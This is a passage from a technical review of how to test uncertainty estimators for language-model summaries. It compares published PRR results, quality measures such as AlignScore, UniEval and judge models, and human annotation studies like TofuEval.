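Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, an early version of their paper on minimum Bayes risk, reached nearly the opposite result on XSum. They tested three base models in two ways. One was greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. In the other setting, the model writes several summaries at a temperature of 1 and delivers the one with the highest probability. The PRRs were:

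| Estimator | Llama 3.1 8B, greedy | Mistral 7B, greedy | Falcon 3 7B, greedy | Llama, most probable sample | Mistral, most probable sample | Falcon, most probable sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.328 | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.464 | 0.330 | 0.099 |
| Perplexity | 0.369 | 0.204 | 0.155 | 0.458 | 0.365 | 0.275 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.164 | 0.194 | 0.164 | 0.134 |
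| Degree matrix | 0.081 | 0.137 | 0.201 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.378 | 0.330 | 0.257 | 0.484 | 0.366 | 0.210 |

For Llama and Mistral, sequence probability beats both sampling methods by a wide margin, but in the LM-Polygraph benchmark it was no better than chance. The choice of model can't fully explain this difference, because both studies include a Mistral 7B base model. The prompts are also unlikely to be the cause, since Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues took their prompts and selection of test items from the benchmark. Both studies also calculate PRR up to a rejection rate of 50%.

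Comparing the Mistral results on all seven datasets narrows the possibilities further. The table shows the PRR of sequence probability with greedy decoding, as reported in the CoCoA study. The translation figures use COMET, a learned measure of translation quality.

| Dataset | LM-Polygraph benchmark | CoCoA study |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.628 |
| CoQA | 0.33 | 0.326 |
| MMLU | 0.47 | 0.474 |
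| GSM8k | 0.47 | 0.471 |
| French to English | 0.31 | 0.315 |
| German to English | 0.45 | 0.451 |
| XSum | 0.06 | 0.287 |

The two studies' results agree almost exactly on six datasets, which would be very unlikely if the model or the decoding differed. They disagree only on XSum, where sequence probability scores 0.06 in the benchmark and 0.29 in the CoCoA study, while semantic entropy scores 0.28 and 0.01. By far the most likely cause is that the studies use AlignScore differently on XSum. The benchmark compares the summary with the reference, whereas the CoCoA study compares it with the article. Mistral's average AlignScore was 0.07 against the reference and 0.80 against the article. Neither paper discusses the discrepancy, and an unreported change to the XSum prompt could also have contributed.

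Copying could explain why the ranking reverses. A base model with an article in its prompt may repeat sentences from it. Copied sentences have high token probabilities and are supported by the article, so sequence probability performs well when summaries are judged against the article. The same sentences may have little in common with a reference that isn't in the article. Agreement between samples may be highest when an article has one obvious main point, which the reference is also likely to contain.

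CoCoA beats plain sequence probability in all six columns, though by only 0.02 to 0.05 for Llama and Mistral with the most probable sample and for Llama with greedy decoding. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues also tried using AlignScore to compare the delivered summary with the samples, which gave CoCoA's highest results on XSum. For the version that uses mean token entropy, this raised the PRR on the most probable sample from 0.451 to 0.561 with Llama and from 0.373 to 0.492 with Mistral. These results need more caution because AlignScore was part of both the estimator and the quality measure, so an error in AlignScore could affect both in the same way. On French translations, where COMET measured quality, the same change lowered the PRR from 0.520 to 0.325 and from 0.708 to 0.547. AlignScore may suit summaries better, but only a test with a different quality measure could show that.

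### Matching the model and its settings

Both studies tested base models on summaries, whereas most organisations use instruction-tuned models. The benchmark includes instruction-tuned versions for question answering, and the sampling methods did worse on them. On TriviaQA, the degree matrix fell from 0.67 for the Mistral base model to 0.52 for the instruction-tuned one, and lexical similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.44. The prompts also differed, so the training may not explain the whole drop. Instruction training may have lowered the scores by making a model's samples more alike, which would leave less disagreement to measure. Instruction-tuned models may also copy less when they summarise, in which case the high PRR of sequence probability in the CoCoA study would not carry over to them.

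The decoding method affects how many bad summaries the test set contains. With Llama, the average AlignScore against the article was 0.848 for greedy summaries and 0.608 for single random samples at a temperature of 1. A test on random samples will therefore include many more failures than readers of greedy summaries would encounter. Some of these failures may also be unusually easy to detect, because they started with an improbable token that greedy decoding would never have picked.

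The way a system chooses its output can greatly change how well an uncertainty method performs. Falcon answered 77.6% of the GSM8k maths problems correctly with greedy decoding, but only 20.5% when the system delivered the most probable of several samples. Perplexity had a PRR of 0.326 on the greedy answers and 1.000, a perfect ordering, on the sampled ones, where sequence probability had −0.175. Choosing by total probability favours short texts, so many of the sampled answers may have skipped the working, and perplexity could have scored perfectly by recognising that one type of failure.

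Estimators that learn from graded examples also need to be tested on documents from datasets they were not trained on. The attention-based regression model of Vazhentsev and colleagues had a PRR of 0.345 on XSum with Llama 3 8B when trained on other XSum articles, but only 0.108 when trained on the study's eight other datasets instead. The lower score was still better than those of the three untrained estimators in the comparison, but the higher one applies only to organisations that can grade a training set of their own documents.

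### Long documents and familiar ones

The average XSum article is 544 tokens long and fits on a page, whereas a patient's record can be a hundred times longer. Summaries of long documents can contain errors that are rare in summaries of short articles. For example, a record may contain both an old dose of a drug and the current one. If a summary reports the old dose, the model may give that error a high probability and repeat it in every sample, because the old dose does appear in the record. A test on short news articles would contain few errors of this kind.

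The outputs in these tests are also short. The benchmark capped output length at the 99th percentile of reference length in each training set, and Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues capped summaries at 128 tokens. A clinic that wants page-long summaries should test on summaries of that length, with graders who have read the whole record.

The standard datasets are also old. XSum's articles date from 2010 to 2017 and have been online ever since, so a current model was probably trained on many of them, including the opening sentences that serve as references. A model that has memorised an article may add a true detail that is missing from the shortened text it is given. The detail would match the reference, and the model would probably give it a high probability, so both the summary and the estimator would look better than they should. Private documents, or ones written after the model's training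 data was collected, avoid this problem. If an estimator does much better on XSum than on recent BBC articles in the same format, memorisation is a likely reason.

### When bad summaries are rare

As models improve, a test set of a given size contains fewer bad summaries, which makes the results less precise. Suppose an estimator has an AUROC of 0.70 on 2,000 summaries. If 400 of them are bad, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.73. If only 20 are bad, the interval is about 0.57 to 0.83, so the estimator could be nearly useless or fairly good. If 1% of summaries are bad, finding 100 bad ones requires checking about 10,000.

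The remaining errors may also be harder to detect. AUROC is an average over the bad summaries, so it depends on what kinds of errors they contain. Suppose 80 of 100 bad summaries are obvious failures, such as repeated words or copyright notices, and the other 20 each have a wrong figure. If the estimator has an AUROC of 0.95 on the obvious failures and 0.55 on the wrong figures, its overall AUROC is 0.87. With a newer model whose only errors are wrong figures, the same estimator would score 0.55.

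Evaluators can get more errors by using a weaker model, raising the temperature or inserting mistakes by hand, but each of these changes the kind of error as well as the number. It is safer to grade more summaries from the model and settings the organisation will use. AUROC doesn't directly depend on the share of bad summaries, so an evaluator can keep all the bad ones and only a random selection of the good ones.

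An estimator saves less work when errors are rare, even if it detects them equally well. In the earlier clinic example, staff found one bad summary for every four they read. If only 10 of the 1,000 summaries were bad and the estimator still placed half of them among the 200 that staff read, staff would find five, or one for every 40 they read. A test should therefore also report how many summaries a reviewer has to read to find a bad one, at the error rate expected in use.

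## Choosing the measure of summary quality

A PRR depends on how the quality measure scores the summaries, and measures often disagree. In a study by He and colleagues, the model BART summarised BBC articles, and sequence probability had a PRR of 0.716 with one measure of consistency, 0.076 with another and −0.049 with a third. To decide which figure to trust, an evaluator has to know how each measure works, which text it compares the summary with and which errors it can detect.

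### Five families of measure

| Family | Examples | Usual comparison text |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ROUGE, BLEU | Reference summary |
| Embedding similarity | BERTScore, LaBSE | Reference summary |
| Entailment and alignment | SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck | Source document, though AlignScore accepts any two texts |
| Trained multi-question evaluators | UniEval | Source document for consistency |
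| Judge models | A prompted GPT or Llama model | Whatever the prompt contains |

Word-overlap measures count the words or word sequences that two texts share. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

Suppose the reference is "The Harwick ferry is out of service for about two weeks because of a cracked hull." A summary that changes only "weeks" to "months" keeps 15 of the 16 words and scores 30/32, or 0.94. The faithful summary "Repairs to the hull have halted the Harwick ferry for a fortnight" shares only "the Harwick ferry for a" in the same order and scores 10/28, or 0.36.

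Embedding measures can give a paraphrase a high score, but changing a fact may barely affect the score, as Hoche and colleagues found with answers to questions. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text. The paper by He and colleagues also uses two measures, called Spearman and Kendall-Tau, that compare embeddings of the summary and the reference. These are different from the rank correlations of the same names, which are used to grade estimators.

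SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and uses an inference model to estimate whether each source sentence entails each summary sentence. Its simplest version scores each summary sentence by its best match and averages the scores, so it can penalise a faithful sentence that combines facts from two places in the source. AlignScore uses a model trained on 4.7 million examples from 15 datasets, according to *CHI* (2026), a paper that proposes a measure with separate scores for different error types. Related measures, including QuestEval, generate questions from one text and check whether the other gives the same answers.

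UniEval gives a trained model a separate yes-or-no question for each dimension, such as whether the summary is consistent with the document, and uses the probability of "yes" as the grade. A judge model is more flexible because the evaluator can write any question and supply any text. But the prompt is then part of the measure, so two studies that both report "GPT consistency" may have measured different things.

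Only a comparison with the source can establish whether a summary is faithful. A comparison with a reference summary can show whether the summary covers what one writer thought important, but it also penalises any supported detail that the writer left out. Readers can't always tell from a measure's name which comparison a study made. The LM-Polygraph benchmark and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) use AlignScore to compare outputs with references, whereas the CoCoA study used it to compare XSum summaries with the source articles.

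### An experiment with 31 measures

He and colleagues used 14 estimators, 31 quality measures, three models and three datasets. One dataset, TofuEval, has 100 dialogue summaries with human annotations. The main experiments used the other two, the 1,906 test emails of AESLC and the 11,334 test articles of XSum, but did not cover every combination:

| Model | Estimators | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| BART | Sequence probability, mean token entropy, Monte Carlo sequence entropy, two density methods, four ensemble methods | 16 |
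| Llama 2 | The first five above and P(True) | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | Number of semantic sets, eccentricity, lexical similarity, sum of Laplacian eigenvalues | 30 |

This gives 900 PRRs across AESLC and XSum. No estimator appears with all three models, so the results can't show whether comparing several samples works better than using token probabilities. The sampling methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because He and colleagues set the temperature to 0. If that setting applied to the samples that the four GPT-3.5 estimators compare, those samples would have been almost identical.

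Of the 31 measures, 20 are grades by GPT-3.5, five are UniEval grades and six are separate measures. An average over all 31 therefore gives almost two-thirds of the weight to GPT-3.5, which is now old and also graded its own summaries. For the GPT-3.5 grades, He and colleagues wrote four prompts and used each to grade relevance, consistency, coherence, fluency and overall quality. One prompt shows the reference but doesn't define the quality being graded. The other three define it and show the reference, the source or both.

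The table shows some of the PRRs for BART on XSum. The GPT-3.5 column uses the prompt without definitions.

| Estimator | UniEval consistency | GPT-3.5 consistency | SummaC | CTC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.716 | 0.122 | 0.076 | −0.049 | −0.098 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.706 | 0.155 | 0.015 | −0.375 | −0.136 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.619 | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.000 | −0.059 |
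| Mahalanobis distance | 0.503 | 0.083 | 0.000 | −0.230 | −0.038 |
| Total uncertainty of the whole summary | 0.228 | 0.030 | −0.023 | −0.203 | −0.073 |

He and colleagues classify the first four measures as measures of consistency, which they define as factual alignment with the input text. But by their descriptions, CTC and this version of the GPT-3.5 grade compare the summary with the reference, as does BARTScore, another of their consistency measures. For SummaC, the comparison text is the reference according to the paper's introduction, but the source according to its appendix. So 0.716 and −0.049 may differ partly because the summaries were compared with different texts. This matters especially on XSum, where some facts appear only in the references.

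The GPT-3.5 prompts with definitions allow a cleaner comparison, because only the text shown to the judge changes. For Llama 2's summaries of emails, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.10 when GPT-3.5 judged consistency against the email and −0.25 when it judged against the reference. Five of the six estimators changed from positive to negative in this way, and the sixth, P(True), was negative both times. The references are subject lines, so a judge may penalise a good summary for including details that the subject line omits. When the prompt included both texts, sequence probability had a PRR of −0.14. He et al. conclude that the reference usually has more influence than the source.

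However, the comparison text does not explain every difference between quality measures. For Llama 2's summaries of BBC articles, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.571 with UniEval consistency and −0.028 with GPT-3.5's consistency grade against the source. If He and colleagues used UniEval as its designers intended, both measured the summary's consistency with the article.

### Reversed rankings and weak estimators

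The study's strongest claim is that switching from one quality measure to another can completely reverse the ranking of estimators. The first two columns below give its example, the PRRs for GPT-3.5's summaries of BBC articles. The overall grade comes from the prompt that shows both the source and the reference.

| Estimator | ROUGE-L | GPT-3.5 overall grade | SummaC | UniEval consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
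| Eccentricity | 0.087 | −0.104 | −0.049 | 0.375 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.076 | −0.102 | −0.120 | 0.483 |
| Sum of Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.057 | −0.098 | −0.030 | 0.316 |
| Number of semantic sets | −0.021 | −0.014 | 0.045 | −0.033 |

ROUGE-L and the overall grade rank the four estimators in opposite orders, but this is weak evidence. By the overall grade, three of the estimators are within 0.007 of each other, while chance can move a PRR by roughly 0.01 even with 11,334 articles. Four estimators also have only 24 possible orders, so two random orders will be identical or exactly reversed one time in 12. The 15 measures that He et al. plot for these summaries form 105 pairs, and about four of those pairs would be exact reversals if all the orders were random.

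SummaC and UniEval consistency also rank the four estimators in opposite orders, and they are a better example because the differences are large. Lexical similarity is the best of the four by UniEval, at 0.483, and the worst by SummaC, at −0.120. The paper does not discuss this pair. Of the 105 pairs of measures, 11 rank the estimators in exactly opposite orders. Many of these reversals repeat one another, because some measures, such as UniEval's grades for consistency and coherence, rank the estimators identically.

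The paper also gives an example of perfect agreement, a correlation of 1 between UniEval relevance and a GPT-3.5 fluency grade for GPT-3.5's summaries of emails. But the published PRRs rank the four estimators differently under the two measures, and the correlation calculated from them is 0.6.

Most of the changes in ranking concern estimators that barely work. For GPT-3.5's summaries of BBC articles, on 25 of the 30 measures no estimator had a PRR above 0.09, and on 16 all four had negative PRRs. Ranking estimators that perform this badly doesn't help anyone choose one. Results were somewhat better for the other models and datasets, but the highest average PRR for any estimator over all measures was only 0.14.

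Only 46 of the 900 PRRs exceed 0.3. UniEval supplied the grades for 43 of them, and the other three used GPT-3.5 grades for relevance. So whether any of these estimators works well depends largely on whether UniEval's grades are right. There is some reason to doubt them, because sequence probability had a PRR of 0.647 with UniEval coherence as the measure on BART's XSum summaries, which are meant to be one sentence long and so have no sentence order to judge. UniEval's grades for coherence and consistency may both reflect some other property of the summaries.

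### What the measures respond to

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested UniEval and five other measures by changing summaries in controlled ways. They started with unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few edits as possible. A good measure should give the corrected version a higher grade, and its grade should barely change when rewording leaves a summary's meaning intact. QuestEval's and SummaC's grades did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. UniEval and AlignScore were sensitive to the corrections but also too sensitive to harmless rewording.

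Ramprasad and Wallace then added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses". This raised the grades from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. Such a phrase submitted alone scored over 0.2 higher than the summary it replaced. In one example, which they chose because the effect was large, the AlignScore grade rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after they added a sentence asserting that the document supported the summary. Few real summaries contain such sentences, but a high grade can come from wording alone, and a language model may also assign high probabilities to stock wording.

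GPT-4o-mini, the judge model in the study, was the most robust of the six, but it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts, each with one summary that matched the document and another that was true in reality but unsupported by the document. It preferred the unsupported summary 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. That is still rare, but the documents that matter most to an organisation, such as updated guidelines or unusual patient records, may be the ones that contradict what a model learned in training.

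### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies compare the measures with human ratings. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 automatic measures and several judge models on seven datasets, without using reference summaries. Two of the datasets have human ratings of the factual consistency of individual news summaries. One contains 239 summaries that BART wrote of XSum articles, and the other contains 235 that an older model wrote of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The table shows correlations with those ratings.

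| Measure, compared with the source | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| QuestEval | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| SummaC | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| BARTScore, generation version | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Majority vote of three judge models | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Overlap with the source is a much better guide on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, probably because models copy more there. The judges do best on both datasets, but their lead on CNN and Daily Mail is smaller than the paper states, because the paper gives 0.48 as the best result for a conventional measure when BARTScore reached 0.57.

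The study's other main figures are less relevant to testing an estimator. It reports correlations of up to 1.0 on patent summaries, but the values and significance levels suggest that these were calculated from the average scores of a few summarisation systems. An estimator must be tested on individual summaries, where a measure's errors don't average out. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) shows how different ranking systems can be from checking individual outputs. Three judge models agreed strongly on the ranking of 28 systems, but GPT-4o's balanced accuracy in checking individual facts was 0.774, where guessing scores 0.5.

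Even a small error rate in labeling sentences matters when one false sentence makes a summary bad. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judge models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. If errors are independent and 10% of labels are wrong, a five-sentence summary has a 41% chance of at least one wrong label.

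Judges did worse than some older measures on long documents. On scientific papers, the best judge set-up tested by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues had a correlation of 0.40 with human accuracy ratings, compared with 0.70 for SummaC. The judges had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so current frontier models may do better. Their study reports that the papers averaged about 27,000 words, but it also reports an average of 105 words for BART's XSum summaries. Both figures are probably character counts, which would make the papers about 4,500 words long. An evaluator with patient records of 50,000 words should therefore test any judge at that length before relying on it.

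Two measures of the same type can also perform very differently. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) correlated each measure with the share of annotators who found an error in 120 short promotional summaries of hotel descriptions. An older entailment model had a correlation of only 0.08, because almost all its scores were close to 0 or 1, while a newer one trained on more data reached 0.67. Simple word overlap with the description reached 0.63, compared with 0.57 for BERTScore and 0.12 for LaBSE.

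Word overlap may work well for hotel summaries because an invented view or swimming pool adds words that aren't in the description. It would work less well for the ferry notice, because a summary could use only words from the notice and still falsely say that the bus had stopped and the ferry was carrying the passengers.

Schmidtová and colleagues also asked judge models to mark the exact words that were wrong. In the group with longer descriptions, two sets of human annotators marked 176 and 154 errors, GPT-4o marked 258 and Gemma 3 marked 85. o3-mini marked very few errors, but its marks were accurate. As a yes-or-no grader, GPT-4o would have classed many more summaries as bad than o3-mini would, so an estimator's AUROC could change with the judge even if the prompt stayed the same.

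No family of measures is best in every case. SummaC was the best conventional measure in several of the tests by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, but *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found it poor for both faithfulness and coverage, and recommends AlignScore for faithfulness. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that researchers have validated measures mainly on news. An organisation that summarises other kinds of text therefore has little published evidence to guide its choice.

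### Using several measures

He et al. recommend using several uncorrelated measures of summary quality, which is a good way to expose fragile results. For example, sequence probability would look excellent in a paper that reported only UniEval consistency for BART on XSum, but adding almost any other measure would show that the result depends on which measure is used.

Low correlation with other measures doesn't show that a measure is good, though. A program that graded summaries at random would be uncorrelated with every other measure and pass the test. The correlations in the study also compare how measures rank four to nine estimators, so two measures could rank the estimators identically and still disagree about most of the individual summaries.

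Averaging the PRRs from all the measures, as the study does at the foot of its tables, can favour the wrong estimator. Suppose that only the first of three measures reflects the harm an organisation wants to avoid. Estimator A has PRRs of 0.5, 0 and 0, and estimator B has PRRs of 0, 0.4 and 0.4. B has the higher average, 0.27 compared with 0.17, but only A helps identify the harmful summaries.

Averaging grades from several measures can reduce random errors, but not errors that the measures share. If four measures all give higher grades to summaries with an empty phrase, their average will too. Averaging measures of different dimensions can also hide which kind of error a summary has. If one summary has a faithfulness of 1 and a coverage of 0.4, and another has the reverse, both average 0.7. The first may leave out an allergy and the second may invent one, and a doctor would need to check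 for these in different ways.

Evaluators should choose one primary measure and report the others separately. An estimator may detect invented facts but miss omissions, so it can have a high PRR for faithfulness and a PRR of zero for coverage. If two measures of faithfulness disagree about an estimator, the evaluator should first check whether both used the source, and then read the summaries on which their grades differ most. Reading fifty of them may show that one measure penalises paraphrases or that the other misses wrong numbers.

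### Starting from the harm

The choice of primary measure should follow from what could go wrong if a bad summary passed unread.

| Harm | What to grade | Comparison text |
|---|---|---|
| A reader acts on a false statement | Whether the source supports each claim | Source |
| A reader never learns an important fact | The share of required facts in the summary | A checklist based on the source, or a reference written for the same readers |
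| A changed term alters the legal or technical meaning | Whether key terms and numbers match exactly | Source |
| A reader can't follow the text | Coherence and fluency | None |

Faithfulness alone would be a poor measure for a clinic that worries about omissions. *TrueBrief* (2026), a study of summaries by small language models, found that faithfulness falls as summaries get longer, because every extra statement could be wrong. The summary "The patient attended the clinic" may be entirely faithful but useless. If faithfulness were the measure, an estimator could get a high PRR just by assigning low uncertainty to short summaries.

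Word overlap is useful where exact terms matter. In patent tests by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, one model turned "RIBS", short for "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", into "bribs coordination". A program that checks whether every technical term in the summary also occurs in the patent would catch this error. The check only helps with terms, though, because a summary can use every term correctly and still misstate how the invention works.

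The evaluator also has to decide how to combine errors into a score for the whole summary. A summary with one false claim out of ten has an average faithfulness of 0.9, and a summary with one false claim out of two has 0.5, but a reader who acts on the false claim could suffer the same harm from either. Where a single error is enough to cause harm, the number of errors, or a yes-or-no label for whether the summary contains any, is a better measure than the average.

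Errors also differ in severity, and most measures ignore this. As *CHI* points out, an ordinary faithfulness score is the same for three wrong names as for three wrong numbers. Schmidtová and colleagues had experts at a hotel booking company review 60 passages that annotators had marked as errors. Of these, 32 were not errors. The experts rated 13 as having a low impact on the business, 13 as medium and two as high, meaning that a customer might demand compensation or the company's reputation might suffer. An estimator that found all 13 low-impact errors but missed the two high-impact ones would still score well on a simple count of errors found.

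Weights can correct for this. A clinic might give a wrong dose a weight of 100, a missing follow-up appointment 20 and an irrelevant detail 1. A summary whose only error is a wrong dose then has a loss of 100, and one with a missing appointment and three irrelevant details has a loss of 23. If the clinic uses this loss as the risk in the running-total PRR, the PRR shows how much of the avoidable harm the estimator removes. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the clinic should also calculate the PRR with other plausible weights.

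Evaluators should settle how they will measure quality before they calculate any PRRs, because choosing the measure afterwards can raise an estimator's ranking. In question-answering experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, perplexity was among the three best estimators in 12.5% of cases when the quality measure was an average over several judge models. That rose to 44.4% when they picked the measure that gave perplexity its best results.

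## Checking the quality measure against human annotators

A quality measure may target the harm an organisation wants to avoid and still grade many summaries wrongly. To check for this, evaluators have people label a sample of summaries and compare the measure's grades with those labels. The labels need checking too, because annotators overlook errors, misread instructions and sometimes disagree for good reasons.

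### How annotators label errors

Annotators label faithfulness by comparing a summary with its source document. They can give the whole summary one label, label each sentence, or mark the exact words that are wrong. Take the summary "The Harwick ferry is out of service for about two months because of a cracked hull. A free bus replaces it." If an annotator marks only "months", 1 of the 21 words counts as wrong, or 5%. If the annotator marks the whole first sentence, 16 of the 21 words count as wrong, or 76%.

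In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge summaries one sentence at a time. They took 100 transcripts of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long, and had five language models summarise three topics from each. Professional linguists marked a sentence as faithful if the transcript stated or implied it, and explained every error they found. A summary counted as faithful only if all its sentences were. The researchers then used the explanations to sort the errors into seven types, shown here with invented examples based on the ferry notice.

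| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic information | The source doesn't contain the information | "The ferry carries 900 passengers a day." |
| Mis-referencing | A real property is attached to the wrong thing | "The free bus entered service in 1987." |
| Opinion stated as fact | Someone's view appears as a fact | "Repairs will take two weeks." |
| Reasoning error | The summary draws a wrong inference | "With two weeks of repairs, the ferry will be back this Friday." |
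| Tense or modality error | A future or possible event appears as a past or certain one | "The repairs took two weeks." |
| Contradiction | The source says the opposite | "The inspector found no crack." |
| Nuanced meaning shift | A paraphrase subtly changes the meaning | "The operator promised to finish in two weeks." |

Omissions need a different method, because there is no faulty sentence to mark. The annotators first listed the key points a good summary of the topic should contain, then checked each summary against the list. Tang and colleagues had also tried a 1-to-5 scale, but the order in which annotators read the summaries affected what they considered important.

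Human annotation is slow. Annotators took an average of 36 minutes to label a set of five summaries for faithfulness and relevance, and another 24 minutes for completeness, or 12 minutes per summary in total. Most of the summaries were only 50 to 70 words long.

### Mistakes and legitimate disagreement

Researchers often report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

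κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of sentences as unfaithful and agree on 90% of all sentences. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Both marked the same 5% of sentences, and each marked another 5% alone. So both marked only a third of the sentences that at least one of them marked.

In TofuEval, kappa for faithfulness was 0.42 on the interviews and 0.34 on the meetings. The annotators' explanations showed that some had marked sentences as unfaithful because the summary was incomplete or off topic. Tang and colleagues removed these false alarms in a second review. They did not look for errors the annotators had missed, so those stayed in the dataset.

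*Averaging Bias* split TofuEval's sentences into smaller claims and had five judge models check each claim, which revealed some errors that the annotators had missed. In 13.9% of the sentences that annotators had accepted, all five judges rejected the same claim or claims. The researchers reread ten of these sentences and confirmed an error in four, including a council resolution numbered 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. If those ten are typical, between 5% and 6% of the accepted sentences contain an error, though ten is a very small sample.

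Labels for whole summaries can be lenient in another way. *Averaging Bias* also examined four benchmarks in which each summary has a single human label. On two of them, the labels correlated better with the share of sentences that a judge found faithful than with the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes a summary bad. This held for all five judges. Results on the other two were mixed. The researchers also reread sentences that every judge had rejected in summaries that people had accepted, and confirmed between 50% and 89% of them as unfaithful.

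A measure that misses isolated errors can agree better with labels given to whole summaries than a stricter measure that detects them. Where one false statement can cause harm, annotators should label every sentence or claim, and the evaluator should derive the summary's label from those labels.

Annotators can still disagree when they have all read carefully. One may accept "Repairs will take two weeks", while another objects that the notice gives only the operator's expectation. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) introduced a category for sentences that the document supports only when combined with outside knowledge. One article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would accept this, but a reader with only the article could not confirm it. A second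 category covers sentences whose possible readings would receive different labels.

Of the 2,044 sentences in the study, 9% depended on outside knowledge and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Together, these two categories made up 16% of GPT-5's sentences, while 6% of its sentences were clearly unfaithful. For a strong model, the treatment of disputed sentences may therefore affect an estimator's result more than the clear errors do.

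A majority vote would hide these cases. An organisation can settle some of them in advance, for example by instructing annotators to reject any statement in a patient summary that relies on outside knowledge. For the rest, the evaluator can calculate each estimator's result twice, counting disputed sentences first as good and then as bad. If a different estimator scores best each time, the test has not shown which one is better.

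### The human experiment by He and colleagues

He et al. used TofuEval to test whether automatic measures and human labels lead to the same conclusions about estimators. Their test covered 100 GPT-3.5 summaries and four black-box estimators that compare several summaries. For each error type, they defined quality as one minus the share of words affected. TofuEval doesn't mark which words are wrong, so the share probably includes every word in a sentence with an error. If so, an error in a long sentence lowers quality more than the same error in a short one.

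The table shows the PRRs against the human labels.

| Error type | Number of semantic sets | Eccentricity | Lexical similarity | Sum of Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic information | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Mis-referencing | 0.04 | −0.46 | 0.13 | −0.22 |
| Opinion stated as fact | −0.18 | −0.71 | 0.55 | −1.12 |
| Reasoning error | −0.33 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Tense or modality error | −0.24 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
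| Contradiction | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Nuanced meaning shift | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.21 | −0.18 |

Lexical similarity has the only positive mean. All four estimators do better than chance on extrinsic information, but none does on all seven types. The means are sensitive to which types are included. Excluding opinions stated as fact raises the mean for the sum of Laplacian eigenvalues from −0.18 to −0.03, which moves it from last place to second.

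Most error types must have been rare in this sample. Tang and colleagues found at least one error in 24.0% of GPT-3.5's interview summaries and 14.7% of its meeting summaries. At those rates, 100 summaries would include about 19 with errors, or an average of fewer than three per type if each had only one type of error. With three equally bad summaries, moving one from the most uncertain position in the ranking to the least uncertain lowers a running-total PRR by 0.67.

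He and colleagues also rescaled the grades for each type of error, so the worst summary has a risk of 1 even if few of its words are affected. A type with one mild case has the same weight in the mean as a type with several serious ones. If every type had three equally bad summaries and the types were independent, the mean PRR of a random estimator would typically be about 0.13 above or below zero, so the 0.21 for lexical similarity is only weak evidence that it works. A single label for any error would have combined all the bad summaries and given a less noisy result.

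Rare errors also create ties, since nearly every summary gets a perfect grade for a given error type. Swapping two equally good summaries doesn't change the PRR, so these ties are harmless. Ties in the uncertainty scores, however, can change the PRR. The number of semantic sets is a whole number, so dozens of summaries may share a score, and the PRR then depends on how the software orders them. Averaging the PRR over many random orders of the tied summaries removes this effect.

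It is also unclear which texts the estimators compared. He and colleagues do not say in their appendix how many samples they drew, or whether they drew them at the reported temperature of 0, which would make the samples almost identical. Tang and colleagues had generated the annotated summaries at a temperature of 0.7, so these may differ from the texts that the estimators compared. He and colleagues also ran the experiment only once, and new samples might change the ranking. They state that they released the scores for every summary with their code, which would let a reader count the ties.

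In a second test, they treated each of 15 automatic measures as an estimator, counting a low grade as high uncertainty. All 15 had a negative mean PRR against the human labels, from −0.05 for UniEval coherence to −0.26 for ROUGE-L. UniEval consistency had a PRR of −0.66 on extrinsic information, which a consistency measure should detect.

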